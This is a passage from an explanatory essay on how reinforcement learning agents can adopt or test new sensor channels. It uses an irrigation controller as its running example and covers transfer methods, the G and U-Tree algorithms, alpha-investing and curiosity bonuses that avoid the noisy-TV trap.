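where $H$ is the length of a run, $n$ the number of runs with the new sensors, $d_S$ and $d_T$ the numbers of old and new features, and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The quantity $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much the action sequence varies the new features in the direction where they vary least. Learning from scratch under the same assumption can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of features or the length of the task.

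The bound is no use in the tenfold case. Ten copies of one reading always change together, so they don't vary in most directions, which makes $\lambda_{\min}$ zero and the bound infinite. The method still succeeds because any map that gives the right total will do.

The assumption of an exact map matters more in practice. In a pole-balancing task where camera images replaced the original sensors, the method reached an average return of 119 after 50,000 steps. When one frame in ten repeated the previous frame, the return was 58. The irrigation controller could gather 50,000 steps of experience only in a simulator of the new sensors.

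In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose only inputs are their own past actions and the rewards they earned, so new readings don't have to be matched to old ones. If a car's reward falls after it steers left, it should steer back, whether the driver's view is a flat map or a three-dimensional scene. They used a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and guidance from an expert policy that had the normal observations.

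These policies reached 95 percent of ordinary policies' performance at moving a point to a target, 66 percent at pole balancing and 70 percent at car racing. Because these policies never use the observations, one trained on the two-dimensional racing game could drive in the three-dimensional version without retraining. It then served as a teacher for a new policy that did use the images, and the new policy came close to the best possible performance after 70,000 steps.

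The reward has to be informative at nearly every step, and a single number carries less of the information needed in a more complicated situation. In the point-moving task, the reward-based policy scored 99 percent of the maximum in one dimension but only 57 percent in six, where a policy with normal observations still scored 99 percent. Sometimes the reward isn't available after the move. Byrd and colleagues found that a program could estimate the reward from images much more easily than the full state. When the program had 100,000 images to learn from in pole balancing, the reward-based policy scored 736 using estimated rewards, while the ordinary policy scored 189 using estimated states, about the same as acting at random.

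Both methods carry over what an agent already does, and neither determines whether a new channel is relevant. If the controller starts receiving a rain forecast as well as soil moisture, the exact undo map returns the moisture and discards the forecast, which is worth 2.4 a morning under Table A. A reward-based teacher doesn't receive the forecast either, so a pupil that copied it perfectly would respond to rain no better than the teacher does. These methods suit replacing the probe, but adding a forecast requires a method that tests whether the new information gives the agent a reason to change its behavior.

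### Making a channel earn its place

*Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) describes the G algorithm, which starts by treating all situations as one state and adds distinctions only when the data support them. As it learns the value of each action, it also records, for each input bit, the values when that bit is 1 and when it is 0. If the two sets of values differ, it splits the state in two on that bit and repeats the process within each half. The result is a decision tree whose leaves are the agent's states.

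This works well for a channel added late, because the trained controller keeps its existing tree and the feed becomes one more candidate for a split. Nothing changes until the feed passes the test. The feed can also pass in one leaf and fail in another, so the controller might use the forecast when the soil is fairly dry but not when it is soaked.

A standard way to compare the two groups is a t-test:

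$$t = \frac{\bar r_1 - \bar r_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average return in each group, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of cases. Suppose that the controller has watered a fairly dry field on 100 mornings under Table A, 40 of them rainy. The rainy mornings average 4 and the dry ones 6. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2, then $t$ is about −4.9, far beyond the usual threshold of 1.96, and the controller splits the state. If the standard deviation is 10, $t$ is about −1, and the controller would need some 800 watered mornings to have an 80 percent chance of a split. The randomised trial needed only 91 at the same noise level, because it measured an interaction of 12 instead of a difference of 2.

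Chapman and Kaelbling compared G with neural networks trained by backpropagation. In one domain G reliably found the optimal policy, while none of the network runs did, whatever their settings. They also concluded that an earlier success with backpropagation was due to its domain being linear. Both methods have changed a lot since, and the comparison is now interesting mainly for the reason they gave, which is that the statistics can be used to predict when G will work.

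G examines one bit at a time, so it can't detect that returns depend on the exclusive-or of two channels. The average return may be the same for both values of each channel, and G then never splits on either one, so it can't discover that splitting on both would help.

McCallum's U-Tree algorithm, designed to handle both too many and too few inputs, can look more than one split ahead. Below each leaf it grows a *fringe* of provisional branches and sorts past experiences into them. A fringe two levels deep separates experiences by pairs of inputs, which makes the exclusive-or pattern visible. But 20 channels make 190 pairs, and each pair of yes-or-no channels divides the data into four groups. If every channel were useless, about nine or ten pairs would still pass a test at the 5 percent level by chance, unless the engineer corrected for multiple comparisons.

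For its test, U-Tree uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \big|F_1(x) - F_0(x)\big|,$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_0(x)$ are the shares of cases in each branch whose expected future reward is at most $x$. With 40 cases in one branch and 60 in the other, the branches differ significantly at the 5 percent level if $D$ exceeds about 0.28. Unlike a t-test, this test also detects differences in spread. A wind reading that made rewards more variable without changing their average could therefore pass, although a controller that maximises average return would have no use for it.

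U-Tree can also split on what an input was a few steps earlier, which gives it a short-term memory. McCallum tested it on a simulated motorway, where the agent had to weave between faster and slower trucks and could look in only one direction at a time. The sensors had over 2,500 possible combinations of readings, and good driving sometimes required remembering three steps, so a table of every three-step history would have had more than 15 billion entries. U-Tree needed 143 states, and it drove better than a set of rules an expert had spent two hours writing.

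Both algorithms split on differences in return, so both would admit the hail warning. *When Do Differences Matter?* requires an agent to separate two situations if they require different behaviour. This standard is similar to Jong and Stone's and closer to what the owner needs. U-Tree could apply it by splitting only when the best action differs, but that takes data from both actions.

An owner who is willing to build a model of the field can choose between two descriptions of the state, one with the feed and one without. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm for making this choice when one description adds features to the other. Its guarantee depends only on the better of the two. Earlier guarantees depended on the combined size of all the descriptions considered, which made them no better than always using the most detailed one. Under the new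 guarantee, the loss from considering a useless feed doesn't grow with the number of possible readings.

### When channels keep arriving

Over the years, a supplier may offer the owner hundreds of channels, one after another. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't work here because it requires all the p-values at once, and the owner doesn't know which channels the supplier will offer later.

Statisticians call this problem *streaming feature selection*. In *alpha-investing*, which Zhou, Foster, Stine and Ungar applied to it in 2006, the program has a budget of error that it spends on each test and partly earns back with each discovery. If the budget is $W_i$ when channel $i$ arrives, the channel must reach a p-value below

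$$\alpha_i = \frac{W_i}{2i}.$$

The program then subtracts $\alpha_i$ from the budget, and adds a fixed reward if the channel passed. If the budget starts at 0.05 and the reward is also 0.05, the threshold for the first channel is 0.025. The channel fails, which leaves 0.025 in the budget. The threshold for the second channel is 0.00625. If that channel passes, the budget rises to about 0.069, and the threshold for the third is about 0.011. The test therefore becomes stricter over a long run of useless channels and less strict after a useful channel.

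The order in which channels are added matters in any such scheme. The program tests whether a new channel improves on the existing inputs, so a barometer may pass if it is added before the rain forecast but would fail if added after it. The owner should retest old channels when a better one is added.

### The trap for curious agents

All these tests need experience that the old policy doesn't provide. Designers often encourage an agent to seek new experience by adding a reward bonus for surprise, for instance one proportional to the agent's error in predicting the next observation. The bonus shrinks in parts of the task that the agent learns to predict, so it explores elsewhere.

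A bonus for surprise can fail when a channel is unpredictable. An agent that can watch a television showing random static will always be surprised, so it may never leave. This is the *noisy-TV problem*. A weather feed that arrives automatically every morning wouldn't cause it, because the surprise is the same whether the controller waters or skips. But if the controller can request a new reading at any time, and the readings are noise, it can collect a bonus for each request.

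In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) included this kind of distraction in their tests. In two grid worlds, the floor changed to random colours whenever the agent used the "drop" action, which was otherwise useless there. In a third, the same action changed the colour of an orb. The agent could control when the colours changed but could not predict what the new colours would be.

Their remedy rewards an agent for what it can still learn instead of for what surprises it. Five networks learn from the same experience to predict the next situation. Where experience is scarce, their predictions differ. On pure noise they come to agree, because the best any of them can do is predict the average, so their disagreement fades even though all five keep making errors. An earlier method, Plan2Explore, already used disagreement as a bonus. *Conditional information gain*, or CIG, also reduces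 the bonus for a step that would teach the agent the same thing as earlier steps in the same plan:

$$r_t = \log\!\big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde K^{-1} \mathbf{k}\big).$$

Here $K_{tt}$ is the networks' disagreement about step $t$, and $\sigma^2 d$ is an estimate of the noise that learning can't remove. The last term is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps already cover. In that term, the vector $\mathbf{k}$ records how closely the disagreement at step $t$ matches the disagreement at each earlier step, and the matrix $\tilde K$ holds the same measure for each pair of earlier steps, with the noise term added to its diagonal.

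For example, suppose the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps and the noise term is 1. The agent earns $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ for the first step. It earns the same for the second step if that step is unrelated to the first, but only $\log(5 - 4^2/5) \approx 0.6$ if the networks disagree about both in exactly the same way. Once the networks agree about random colours, the agent earns $\log 1 = 0$ for changing them, however often it does so.

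Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on 12 tasks, five of which had a noisy television. The agents received no reward from the tasks themselves. On each of the three noisy grid worlds, CIG reached the goal most often, Plan2Explore also reached it regularly, and the other five methods almost never did. CIG also had the best overall score across the 12 tasks.

In a version of one maze without noise, a method that seeks out varied situations reached the goal about twice as often as CIG, but this advantage disappeared when noise was added. On a noisy button puzzle, a method that combined Plan2Explore with a bonus for variety within each episode covered more of the possibilities than CIG. Joseph and colleagues could not explain this second result.

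The remedy keeps an agent away from channels that it can't learn to predict, but it doesn't identify the channels that the agent needs. For example, the temperature in a distant city is irrelevant to the field but partly predictable, so the networks' predictions of it would take some time to converge. The bonus would be more useful to the irrigation controller if the five networks also predicted the reward. If their training data didn't include skipping watering on a rainy morning, their predictions of the reward for doing so would probably differ, and the bonus would encourage the controller to try it.
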